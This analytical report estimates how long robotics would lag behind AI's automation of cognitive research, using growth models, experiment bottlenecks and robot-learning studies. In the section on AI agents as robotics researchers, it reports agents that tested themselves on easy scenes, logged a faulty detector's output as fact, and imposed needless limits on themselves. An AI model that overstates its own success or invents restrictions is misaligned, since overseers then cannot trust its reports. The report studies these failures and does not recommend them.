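The formula so far treats research input as a single quantity, which implies that AI labour can substitute for physical work such as replacing a broken gripper. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that developers can test an automated AI researcher inside a computer, whereas testing a better control algorithm for robots requires real-world trials. Physical experiments are therefore a likely bottleneck input, one that abundant AI labour cannot easily replace.

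To include them, let A be AI labour and E be physical experiments, each measured relative to its level before the jump, and combine the two:

X = [s × E^r + (1 − s) × A^r]^(1/r)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity combination. The weight s is the importance of experiments, and r measures how well one input can replace the other. At r = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. As r becomes more negative, each input becomes less useful without more of the other.

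When r is negative and AI labour grows without limit, A^r shrinks to zero and only the experiments are left:

X = s^(1/r) × E

If the number of experiments stays the same, unlimited AI labour can raise research input by at most a factor of s^(1/r). With s = 0.3, the cap is about 11 when r is −0.5 and about 1.8 when r is −2.

| AI labour | X if r = 0 | X if r = −0.5 | X if r = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
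| 10 times as much | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 126 | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 11.1 | 1.8 |

The column for r = 0 is the borderline case in which experiments slow research down without capping it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this case when they allow for physical inputs. They give cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of US research spending, and leave 0.3 for physical labour and equipment. They calculate that making technology advance ten times faster would then require about 80 times as much cognitive labour, up from 21.5 times without the physical inputs. They see this as a small obstacle because they expect AI labour to grow at least ten-million-fold in a decade. With r at −2, the obstacle would be decisive, because the first tenfold increase in AI labour would produce nearly all the gain that AI labour ever could.

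The earlier lag formula still works when AI labour is unlimited, with the cap replacing m and the growth rate of experiments replacing g. For robots that are 40 years away at the old pace, with k = 0.75 and r = −0.5, the lag is 6.6 years if the number of experiments never grows and 4.6 years if it grows by 22% a year. At r = −2, the lag is 25 years without growth and 10.5 years with it. When experiments are hard to replace, most of the benefit comes from running more of them. A company could then do more for robotics by building a second test hall than by running another million AI systems.

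People might supply some of those extra experiments. Davidson's 2023 study has a similar but looser cap, because when AI takes over some tasks, the people who did them move to the tasks that remain. If AI does 70% of research tasks and everyone moves to the other 30%, each remaining task gets more than three times as many people. The cap then rises from 11 to 37 for r = −0.5, and from 1.8 to about 6 for r = −2. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to run more experiments under AI direction, and robots to take over later. But the looser cap is probably too generous, because a robotics laboratory would need more robots to test, spare parts and space as well as more people.

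AI could also get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. It estimates that, as AI systems improve at this, the progress from each unit of experimental computing power doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In the equation, making each experiment twice as useful has the same effect as doubling E, so it would double the cap whatever the value of r. However, this evidence concerns experiments on computers. In robotics, choosing better which gripper to test next wouldn't make the motor last longer during the test, but it could save a laboratory from building several grippers that wouldn't work.

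The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises Jones's work as finding that steps which are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. Choosing r is difficult for a robotics modeller. Davidson's best guess for tasks in the economy is −0.5, based on evidence that Davidson describes as only weakly relevant, and a value for robotics research would be a further guess based on that one.

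### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates three things that grow over time: the efficiency of AI software, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the money spent on the largest training run. Their product is the effective compute used to train the best AI system. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks once training uses the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10^36.

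At each step, the simulation determines which tasks AI can do, adds AI labour to research on software and chips, and calculates how much both improve. The next step starts from the improved software and chips, so progress in one step speeds up the next. AI labour also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

Human investment grows faster after what Davidson calls "wake up", when companies and governments notice how valuable AI has become. The best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The labour and equipment going into chip research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%. Davidson bases this partly on how fast American research spending on defence and space grew after the Second World War. Growth in human labour for software research rises from about 20% a year to 25%. The effects of money and AI multiply, so if investment doubles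 the input to chip research and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large.

Extra money works slowly at first, because the model ties progress to all the research done so far. If annual spending on chip research switched from 5% growth to 17%, the accumulated total would take about eight years to grow at more than 10% a year. Investors could also wake up to robotics. Suppose the illustrative formula has no AI jump, k = 0.75, and good robots 40 years away if research input stays constant. Raising the growth of research input from 4% to 17% a year would then cut the wait for good robots from 26 years to 14. If investors wake up before cognitive automation, some of the robotics research will already be finished when the lag begins.

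The model also limits what AI labour can do alone by assigning a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI systems can replace. For software, the equipment is computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI for every cognitive task, without additional equipment, could raise economic output about sixfold and progress in chip research about a hundredfold. If robots would otherwise be 40 years away and research input did not grow further, a sixfold speed-up would leave a lag of nearly seven years, and a hundredfold speed-up a lag of about five months.

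The Full Takeoff Model forecasts when AI can do cognitive tasks, so estimating a date for physical automation requires adding a robotics lag. The lag could be a fixed number of years, or it could come from simulating robotics as another technology with its own budget, diminishing returns and share of the AI labour. The model's treatment of chips would be a reasonable template, because chip research also needs physical experiments and the model already includes a delay between designing better chips and producing them.

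### Research fields that speed each other up

In the Full Takeoff Model, progress in software and chips contributes to further progress in both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) generalises this idea to an innovation network, in which an economy has several research sectors and research or automation in one makes research in others more productive.

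The network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software makes AI researchers more productive, who then improve software and other technologies further. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. If the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

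The production function gives a simple version of this condition for a single sector. If a 1% improvement in a technology raises the research input into it by f%, then

growth accelerates if f × k / b > 1

The ratio k/b is the number of times a technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. Davidson estimates this ratio at about 5 for chips and 1.25 for AI software, so for the loop to accelerate, f must exceed about 0.2 for chips and 0.8 for AI software. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy, k = 0.75 and b = 2.4, give a ratio of 0.31, so f would have to exceed 3.2. Ordinary technology is therefore unlikely to explode by itself, but it might as part of a network that includes AI.

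Davidson, Halperin and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. In practice some limit would intervene, so the result is best read as a sign of very rapid acceleration. The singularity also depends on at least slight automation in the other sectors.

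They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is consistent with the cap on research input, which assumed a constant s. If robots gradually learn to set up and run tests, s, the share of research that AI cannot do, falls. At r = −0.5, reducing s from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the cap from 11 to 100, but at r = −2 the cap rises only from 1.8 to 3.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the opposite case, in which the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks too slowly and growth falls back as people become the limiting factor. For robotics, the outcome depends on how soon robots can do useful work in robotics laboratories.

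The network paper has no robotics sector, but it is fairly clear where one would go. Robotics would receive AI researchers from the software sector, computing power from the chip sector, and money from the rest of the economy. In return, robots could run physical experiments and build test equipment, chip factories and more robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe robots building robots in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so if they also improve robot technology even slightly, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Davidson et al. think it about 80% likely that a loop in which AI and robots produce more chips would accelerate by itself.

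A sketch with two sectors shows what a modeller would have to estimate. Suppose that AI and robotics would each slow down if left alone. Every 1% improvement in AI reduces AI's own growth rate by 0.2%, after allowing for the help AI gives itself, and every 1% improvement in robots reduces theirs by 1%. Each sector also raises the other's growth rate. The two accelerate together if

(effect of AI on robotics) × (effect of robotics on AI) > 0.2 × 1

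If a 1% improvement in AI speeds up robotics by 0.8%, the two sectors take off only if a 1% improvement in robots speeds up AI by more than 0.25%. At 0.1% both eventually slow down, and at 0.3% both take off, although neither could alone.

The robotics lag doesn't depend on whether AI and robotics take off together. It ends once robots can do nearly all manual work, and AI could get them there even if robots did nothing to speed up AI. Most of the help from robots would also come late, since a robot that can't yet do an electrician's job won't do much to build a chip factory. The effect of AI on robotics is therefore the more important number for predicting when physical work will be automated. The reverse effect matters more for how fast the economy grows afterwards.

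The same distinction limits what a forecast of fast overall technological progress can tell us about robotics. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that average progress can rise enormously even if some fields make none, because mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy research could compensate. That is a good defence of their claim about a century of progress in a decade, but it also means the claim could be true even if robotics advanced slowly. They do, however, list robotics among the areas where simulation could often replace physical experiments.

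### Diminishing returns that nobody has measured for robots

A modeller who adds robotics to any of these models needs a value for b, and would probably borrow one from another field. The usual method compares how fast a technology improved with how fast the research input grew. The most useful results here are:

| Technology | Doublings of the technology per doubling of research | Source |
|---|---|---|
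| Computer chips | 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1) | Davidson, as used in *GATE* |
| AI software | 1.25 | Davidson |
| AI software, counting only cognitive research | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill |
| Whole economy | 0.31 | Calculated from MacAskill and Moorhouse |

None of these works gives an estimate for robotics. Making one would require several decades of data on how much robots improved and how much the world spent on improving them. For chips, performance is measured by the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the estimate of 5.2 uses data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. Robots have no equally simple measure. A falling price for industrial arms would capture only part of the progress, and it would combine the effects of research with those of what manufacturers learn from making more arms.

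Borrowing estimates from the wrong field could change the forecast a lot. Suppose robots have to become ten times better, are currently improving by 20% a year, and research input stays constant. The remaining work would take about 13 years with the chip estimate and k = 0.4. It would take about 520 years with the figures for the whole economy, because each improvement would make the next one much harder.

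AI research would narrow the difference. If research input jumped a hundredfold and then grew by 22% a year, the lag would be 1.9 years with the chip figures and 8.3 years with those for the whole economy. But a hundredfold jump assumes that experiments don't limit research input. If experiments cap the jump at a factor of 1.8, as in the example with r = −2, and themselves grow by 22% a year, the lags become about 7 and 26 years. Robotics probably falls between chips and the whole economy, but that is a judgement about what kind of technology a robot is, which the economic models can't settle.

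## Control software: what AI researchers can speed up

AI researchers will probably help most with control software, because it is the part of a robot most like the AI software whose returns to research Davidson estimated. But developers also have to test controllers on real machines, which takes robots, objects and time. The research speed-up depends on how many hours of this testing AI researchers can do without.

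### How developers make a general controller

Many developers now build controllers around a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into the robot's next movements. They train it first on a broad mix of data and then on examples of a particular task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks starts with this broad training.

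The examples usually come from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says that an operator does the task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learns from the recordings. AI researchers can choose which examples to collect, discard bad ones and design learning methods that need fewer. They can also write a program that does the task and use its successful runs as demonstrations. This saves the operator's time, but the program still has to run on a robot or in a simulator.

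Better equipment can save robot time too. *SuperSuit* (2026) tests a system that lets people record most demonstrations without the robot. Collecting 410 demonstrations of crate stacking took about 13 hours with this system, including less than one hour on the robot, compared with about 31 hours by remote control. The controller trained on the system's demonstrations succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for the one trained on remote-control demonstrations. The system cut robot time more than thirtyfold, but total collection time by only a little more than half.

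Video of people working can be collected without robots. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video, then trained them further for robot tasks. The robots' scores rose steadily with the amount of video, even though the people in it weren't doing the robots' tasks. AI could sort and label such video on a huge scale, but people would still have to film it.

A simulator replaces the robot with a computer model of its body and surroundings, and AI researchers can do nearly all the work there. In Eureka, a 2023 system, a language model wrote the reward code, which scores a simulated robot's attempts so that the robot can learn by trial and error. A later system, Eurekaverse, generates whole training environments. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full run costs about $15 in language-model fees and takes 24 hours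 on eight graphics processors. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes HARBOR, a system in which a team of AI agents builds the simulated environments, designs the rewards and tunes the learning.

Training also needs only computers. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, using four graphics processors at once. Much of its work was ordinary engineering, such as dealing with a simulator that wouldn't start properly. AI agents already do similar work for software companies.

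The last step is to try the controller on a real machine. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that developers don't have to do this when they test a language model. Someone also has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. AI could do this from camera images, but it isn't yet very reliable. On one test that Li and colleagues cite, the best of thirteen AI detectors scored 0.77 at telling success from failure, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

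### What robots could do on their own in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks, using the best robot they could find for each.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
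| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots did best where small errors don't matter or where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. In warehouses, reliability was over 99%. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% of the towels were good enough. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with objects, places and tasks that weren't in the training data. No robot had attempted the full job of cabling a PC, which is more orderly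 work than rewiring an old house.

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks. Both figures could be right, since a robot that has learned to fold shirts may not be able to clean a pan.

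By October, general AI models could do a fair amount with robot arms in a laboratory. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control two arms directly, choosing each movement from fresh camera images. It averaged 88% on five tasks, including stacking blocks and arranging letters into a word, but took about 13 minutes per attempt. Anthropic found that when a language model supervised a specialised controller, in this case a vision-language-action model, the controller still did somewhat worse overall, although the strongest supervisors helped with tasks it couldn't do alone.

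### How much more data helps

More data makes controllers more reliable, but sometimes only up to a point. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a robot's failure rate at folding clothes fell from 66% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 16% with 120 hours, roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. With 160 hours, the failure rate was 18%, rather than the 12% expected if that trend had continued.

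The remaining failures happened when the robot got into difficulties that expert operators had avoided, so the demonstrations didn't cover them. More expert demonstrations couldn't fix this, and someone had to watch the robot and step in when it went wrong. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reported a similar plateau in a controller trained to stack cups in simulated worlds. Performance started to rise again when an AI agent collected the corrections. AI can therefore do some of the correcting, at least in simulation.

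Precise work can need far more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) examines three tasks, one of which is putting a peg in a hole, and finds that the amount of data N fits the equation

ln N = A + B / (P − c)

P is the error the task allows, and A, B and c are constants fitted to the results. The amount of data needed grows without limit as P shrinks towards c. Suppose c is 1 mm, and tightening the tolerance from 5 mm to 3 mm takes ten times as much data. Tightening it from 3 mm to 2 mm would take another hundred times as much. If this pattern holds widely, the most delicate manual jobs could form a long tail like the one in Korinek and Suh's model, unless someone finds a method that avoids the problem.

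Making training data more varied can help a robot more than adding demonstrations. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), researchers trained a robot to throw away rubbish. With four kinds of object in the training data, doubling the demonstrations of each made a noticeable difference, but with 16 kinds it made almost none. Adding more kinds of object kept helping, though by less each time. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, success on 100 unfamiliar scenes kept rising as the same number of demonstrations was spread over more simulated worlds. These results support the case for a large research speed-up, because AI agents can produce varied simulated worlds much more cheaply than people can set up varied kitchens.

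These studies mostly keep the learning method fixed and change the data. AI researchers would also work on the method, and a better one might get the same result from a tenth of the demonstrations. A data curve doesn't show how fast methods improve, so the studies don't supply the missing value of b, the measure of diminishing returns to research, for robotics.

### Why physical trials could hold research back

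Inference Magazine's essay argues that AI researchers would probably improve robot learning more slowly than they improve AI itself. One reason is the shortage of data. Google tried to gather more with a "farm" of robot arms that practised around the clock, but later closed it. Robots' mistakes can also be more dangerous, since a language model's errors usually do little damage but a self-driving car's can kill someone. The essay's main reason is that researchers must test each new robot algorithm on real robots.

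Such tests can take a long time. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a controller that succeeds 92% of the time from one that succeeds 90% takes about 3,200 trials of each. At four minutes a trial, testing both would take one robot more than 400 hours. A laboratory with a thousand AI researchers could easily have more ideas than it could test. It can look for larger improvements, which take fewer trials to detect, but much of the progress from 90% to 99.9% reliability may consist of small ones.

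The essay partly answers its own objection by suggesting that AI researchers could design better simulators, and methods that learn more from each example, so fewer trials are needed. Laboratories already do much of their testing in simulation. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison in which the Toyota Research Institute ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. But according to the essay, large simulated-world models will probably help more with planning and coarse movement than with fine motor control.

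Rivière and Denain report that what robots learn in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably for navigation than for handling objects, where contact forces matter. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether programs written by AI agents that succeed in simulation also succeed on a real robot.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI coding agents on the same task in simulation and on a real robot. Each agent had to write a program that pushes a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, two of them reaching a 95% success rate in about two hours. Two of the three failed on the real robot, where friction and the movements of the robot and the block varied from one attempt to the next. An agent's success in simulation was therefore a poor guide to its success on the real robot, though the experiment tested how well the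 agents could do research in each setting, not whether one finished program worked in both.

Real robots also wear out and damage things. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robots squashed a real banana and wore through their gripper pads. The team also had an agent learn to type on a number pad with a 22-joint robot hand. It learned entirely on the real hand, and within 2.5 hours of starting it could type more than five digits a second. The team later found it hard to build an accurate simulation of the hand, so in this case a few hours of robot time were easier to get than a good simulator.

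The data argument therefore makes a good case that control research will still need robots, but it is less convincing about how many. Developers have already cut robot time by using human video, wearable recording equipment and varied simulations, and AI researchers could improve all of these. They could also use each real trial to correct the simulator, making many later simulated trials more realistic.

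### AI agents as robotics researchers

AI models have quickly become better at the engineering around a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). One team could use the AI model Claude. It finished seven of eight tasks, against six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed. The Claude team's biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team got stuck on this until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. Anthropic acknowledges that two teams of its own employees, tested for one day, are a small and unusual sample.

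Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. The only human help was someone to plug in the laptop and approve the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged under ten minutes over three trials. It still couldn't make the robot nudge the ball back to the start, because this required noticing each error and quickly correcting it. The tasks also used the robot's existing walking controller, so the nineteenfold gain over the faster team applies to connecting and programming a finished robot and shouldn't be used as the research speed-up for control software.

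Xiao and colleagues tested something closer to research. People first helped the AI agents build an automatic way to reset the scene and check the result. Without human help, the agents then read the literature, rewrote the training code, ran experiments on real robots and studied the failures. Their robots eventually reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counted as successful if the robot completed the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded about 40% of the time on a single try could score 99%. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is a useful skill, but an electrician's robot wouldn't always get another try.

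In the largest experiment of this kind, Wang and colleagues tested seven AI models on 330 simulated and five physical tasks. In the physical part, each agent could practise a task for up to 12 hours on a two-armed robot and had to learn to reset the scene itself. The researchers then froze its program and tested it once on each of ten scenes that a person had arranged. They also tested live control, in which the AI model chooses movements during the task, on five scenes per task. The percentages below include half credit for partial success, and block stacking is scored by tower height.

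| Task | Fable 5.1, frozen program | GPT-6 Astra, frozen program | GPT-6 Astra, live control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a bowl | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Turn a cup upright | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Stack blocks | 71 | 17 | 60 |
| Spell "SEAR" with letters | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Average | 70 | 41 | 88 |

Each agent had only one practice run per task, so the ranking is uncertain. But the agents' tests of their own work were repeatedly too easy. Practice usually ended after ten successes in a row. Six runs reached that point, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded on all ten of the researchers' test scenes. The agents had been resetting the practice scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. For example, when Claude Opus 5 practised pushing the T-shaped block, it had to turn the block by more than 90 degrees in only 10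 of 64 attempts, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

Agents also kept relying on wrong conclusions. In simulation, one agent built a detector to check whether it had placed an object correctly. The detector reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong on 91% of them, but the agent recorded its output as fact and kept using it. The researchers reviewed all 116 failed or partly failed tests on the real robot and found none in which the scene made the task physically impossible. In 87 of them, the program had stopped because of a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen. Fable 5.1, for example, decided that it couldn't reach beyond 49 cm, although tilting the gripper slightly would have extended its reach to 56 cm. Better software could probably have prevented most of these failures without changing the robot, though these were simple tabletop tasks.

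The agents also trained vision-language-action models in simulation, using successful runs of their own programs as demonstrations. On one set of household tasks, the trained models scored 94%, almost exactly the same as the programs. On a harder set, they scored 47% against the programs' 68%. The harder set's simulator was slower and produced only about a seventh as many demonstrations per hour. The models averaged 21% on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94% on those with at least 300. Some of that difference must come from easy tasks producing more successes, but Wang and colleagues identify the shortage of demonstrations as the limit. Experiments can therefore be a bottleneck even when no robot is involved, although buying more computers is easier than running more robots.

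### Whether more AI labour has made research faster

Broader evidence from 2026 shows that AI is doing much more research work, but its effect on the pace of progress is smaller or less certain. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. In robotics, checking an idea often requires more trials on a robot.

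AI research is a more favourable case because its experiments run on computers. Still, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts, but people were still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI was writing over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

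In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The company had released four models in five weeks, so this may reflect a real change since October. But Kavukcuoglu didn't give a speed-up that a modeller could use, and the October finding came from a formal assessment. Neither of the company's statements about its own pace measured robotics, but they suggest that a modeller shouldn't assume that research gets ten times faster as soon as AI writes most of the code.

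Xiao and colleagues provide a small measurement from robotics itself. They gave each AI agent its own robot and let the agents share their results. Going from one agent and robot to eight cut the time needed to master the block-pushing task from about five hours to two, a 2.5-fold speed-up. In the research production function, k measures how much adding researchers in parallel helps, so

8^k = 2.5, which gives k = ln(2.5) / ln(8) = 0.44

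For inserting pins, the time fell from just over 90 minutes to about 40, which gives a k of about 0.4. As the team grew, agents spent more time summarising each other's work, each robot spent more time idle, and the AI computation needed for a successful controller rose much faster than the time fell.

These searches for a single controller lasted only a few hours, so they are weak evidence about years of research by a whole field. Their k is much closer to 0.4, *GATE*'s starting value for chip research, than to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75. The experiment also added a robot with every agent, so adding agents alone would probably have helped less.

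## Robot bodies: designing them and building them in numbers

Better control software can't strengthen a weak robot hand or give it a sense of touch. If most manual work needs much better hands than today's, the robotics lag depends on how far AI can speed up research on materials, motors and sensors. If today's machines would be good enough with better control software, the lag is mostly the time it takes to manufacture robots.

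### The case that hands need slow research

Brooks bases this case on touch in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some nerve endings detect an object starting to slip, and muscles sense the force they exert. A volunteer filmed by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With numbed fingertips, the same person took about four times as long and couldn't pick up a match that had fallen on the table.

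Robot hands have improved slowly. The most common type is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers since then, but Brooks writes that none has been strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. Touch is also hard to record. Speech recognition and image labelling built on decades of work on microphones and cameras, but nobody has a comparable way to store and replay what a hand feels. Researchers at MIT have made a start with a glove that moves a touch-sensing robot hand alongside the wearer's own.

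Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His estimate is for research done by humans. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

Inference Magazine's essay adds that robot hands are weak. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, which its makers advertise as the world's most advanced five-fingered hand, can carry 4 kg. Part of the problem is the actuators, the parts that produce movement. Electric motors produce little turning force for their weight, react slowly, and perform worse as they get smaller, so they are poorly suited to fingers.

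The essay uses the projects of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, as a guide to what is missing. Three groups are working on artificial touch. One of them is making a single electronic skin that combines strain and temperature sensors with a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Five groups are developing artificial muscles, such as layers of liquid droplets that squeeze together when a current flows. Three more want to build robots that need fewer gearboxes, for example by replacing a gearbox with an arrangement of magnets.

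AI could help with all of this by suggesting materials or working out where to put sensors so that the wiring stays manageable. But Inference Magazine argues that simulation can't fully replace testing whether a material survives a month of heavy use. Very good AI would reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them, and the time needed to make and test them would then limit how fast hardware research could go. The argument that this research will be slow therefore depends on how many rounds of prototypes remain, which neither Brooks nor Inference Magazine estimates.

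### The case that today's machines are nearly good enough

Binder thinks robots lack intelligent control much more than they lack good bodies. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But because they couldn't see or think, engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense, so the arms have mostly done repetitive work.

Binder's main evidence is remote operation. People have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. This was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, because elsewhere the operator could do the job by hand. An AI operator wouldn't take up a person's time. A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's essay similarly argues that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot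 within hours, so an AI that couldn't do the same would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent.

Like Brooks, Binder cites experiments with numbed fingertips, but he draws the opposite conclusion. People without feeling in their fingertips are clumsy, but they can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. Amputees farm, weld and do construction work with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and give almost no sense of touch. Binder and Brooks largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether slow, clumsy work is good enough.

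A slow robot might often be good enough. A machine that takes four times as long as a person but works all 168 hours of the week does as much as a person working 42 hours. The longer hours don't help if the robot drops one glass in ten or if a customer is waiting, but many factory jobs could tolerate the slow pace.

Recent events also favour Binder. Brooks cited fifteen challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, as examples of the dexterity that humanoids lack. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder set, which robots have not yet completed.

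Employers can also redesign the work. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a welding torch if an engineer bolts the torch to its arm. Builders can assemble a power room in a factory and deliver it as one unit, and repair crews can swap out a broken module and fix it later on a bench. *Toward deep automation* goes further and argues that the crucial step is to automate the design and construction of production machines. A fast production line may need many specialised machines that each make a single motion, and designing them is expensive. The design work is largely cognitive, so AI could do it without a better robot hand.

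Binder's case has gaps, however. Videos of remotely operated humanoids show light household tasks such as loading a dishwasher, but none shows digging or the use of power tools. A body that can do a task once for a video may also break down too often to be useful. Binder relies on a general impression that construction work is coarse and heavy, and hasn't checked it task by task. Binder also leaves out work such as nursing, childcare and home repairs, where robots would have to deal with people and old houses as they are. Brooks's concerns about touch are much more relevant to that work.

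### The tasks most likely to resist

Binder divides manual work in heavy industry into three kinds. Half is in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction and mining, where machines must handle weather and uneven ground. The remaining 18% is maintenance and repair, the hardest kind because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places.

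The tasks that Binder is least sure about are hard for different reasons:

- **Flexible materials.** Machines can cut, strip and join wires, but none can lay out a complete set of car wiring. Cables have no fixed shape, and cheap labour has so far made automation unattractive.
- **Work by feel.** A mechanic may have to reach a connector behind a flange or a screw deep inside a cabinet without seeing it. Today's grippers have almost no sense of touch, and Binder thinks automation may lag longest here.
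- **Pushing hard in awkward places.** A person braced against something solid can push about three times harder than one standing freely. A robot could clamp itself to a heavy weight, so this looks easier to solve than the other two.

New factories could avoid many of these tasks by using fittings that machines can reach and connect. Old equipment is harder, and Binder expects owners to scrap some of it and keep paying people to repair the rest. An electrician working in old houses would therefore be among the last replaced, even if robots could already wire a new factory.

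### What the hardware dispute means for a model

In the earlier lag formula, L0 is the number of years that robots would still need to become good enough if research input stayed at its old level. Binder's view implies a very low L0 for robot bodies, at least in industry, and Brooks's a high one.

If L0 is one year, k is 0.75 and research input grows by 22% a year with no jump, the design work takes about eleven months after cognitive automation. A tenfold jump in research input shortens this by nine months, to about two. With L0 at 40 years, as in the earlier example, the same jump saves more than eight years. So a research-output model matters most if Brooks is right about the hardware, and less if Binder is right that robotics needs little research and most of the lag comes from building the robots.

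### How many robots factories could make

Epoch AI's production study estimates how quickly manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. It assumes that people still run the factories and leaves out robots that help to build robots, so its estimates are probably too low for a world after cognitive automation. The last column below shows what Epoch AI considers possible if demand surges at the end of 2027.

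| Machine | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No separate estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million |

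The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

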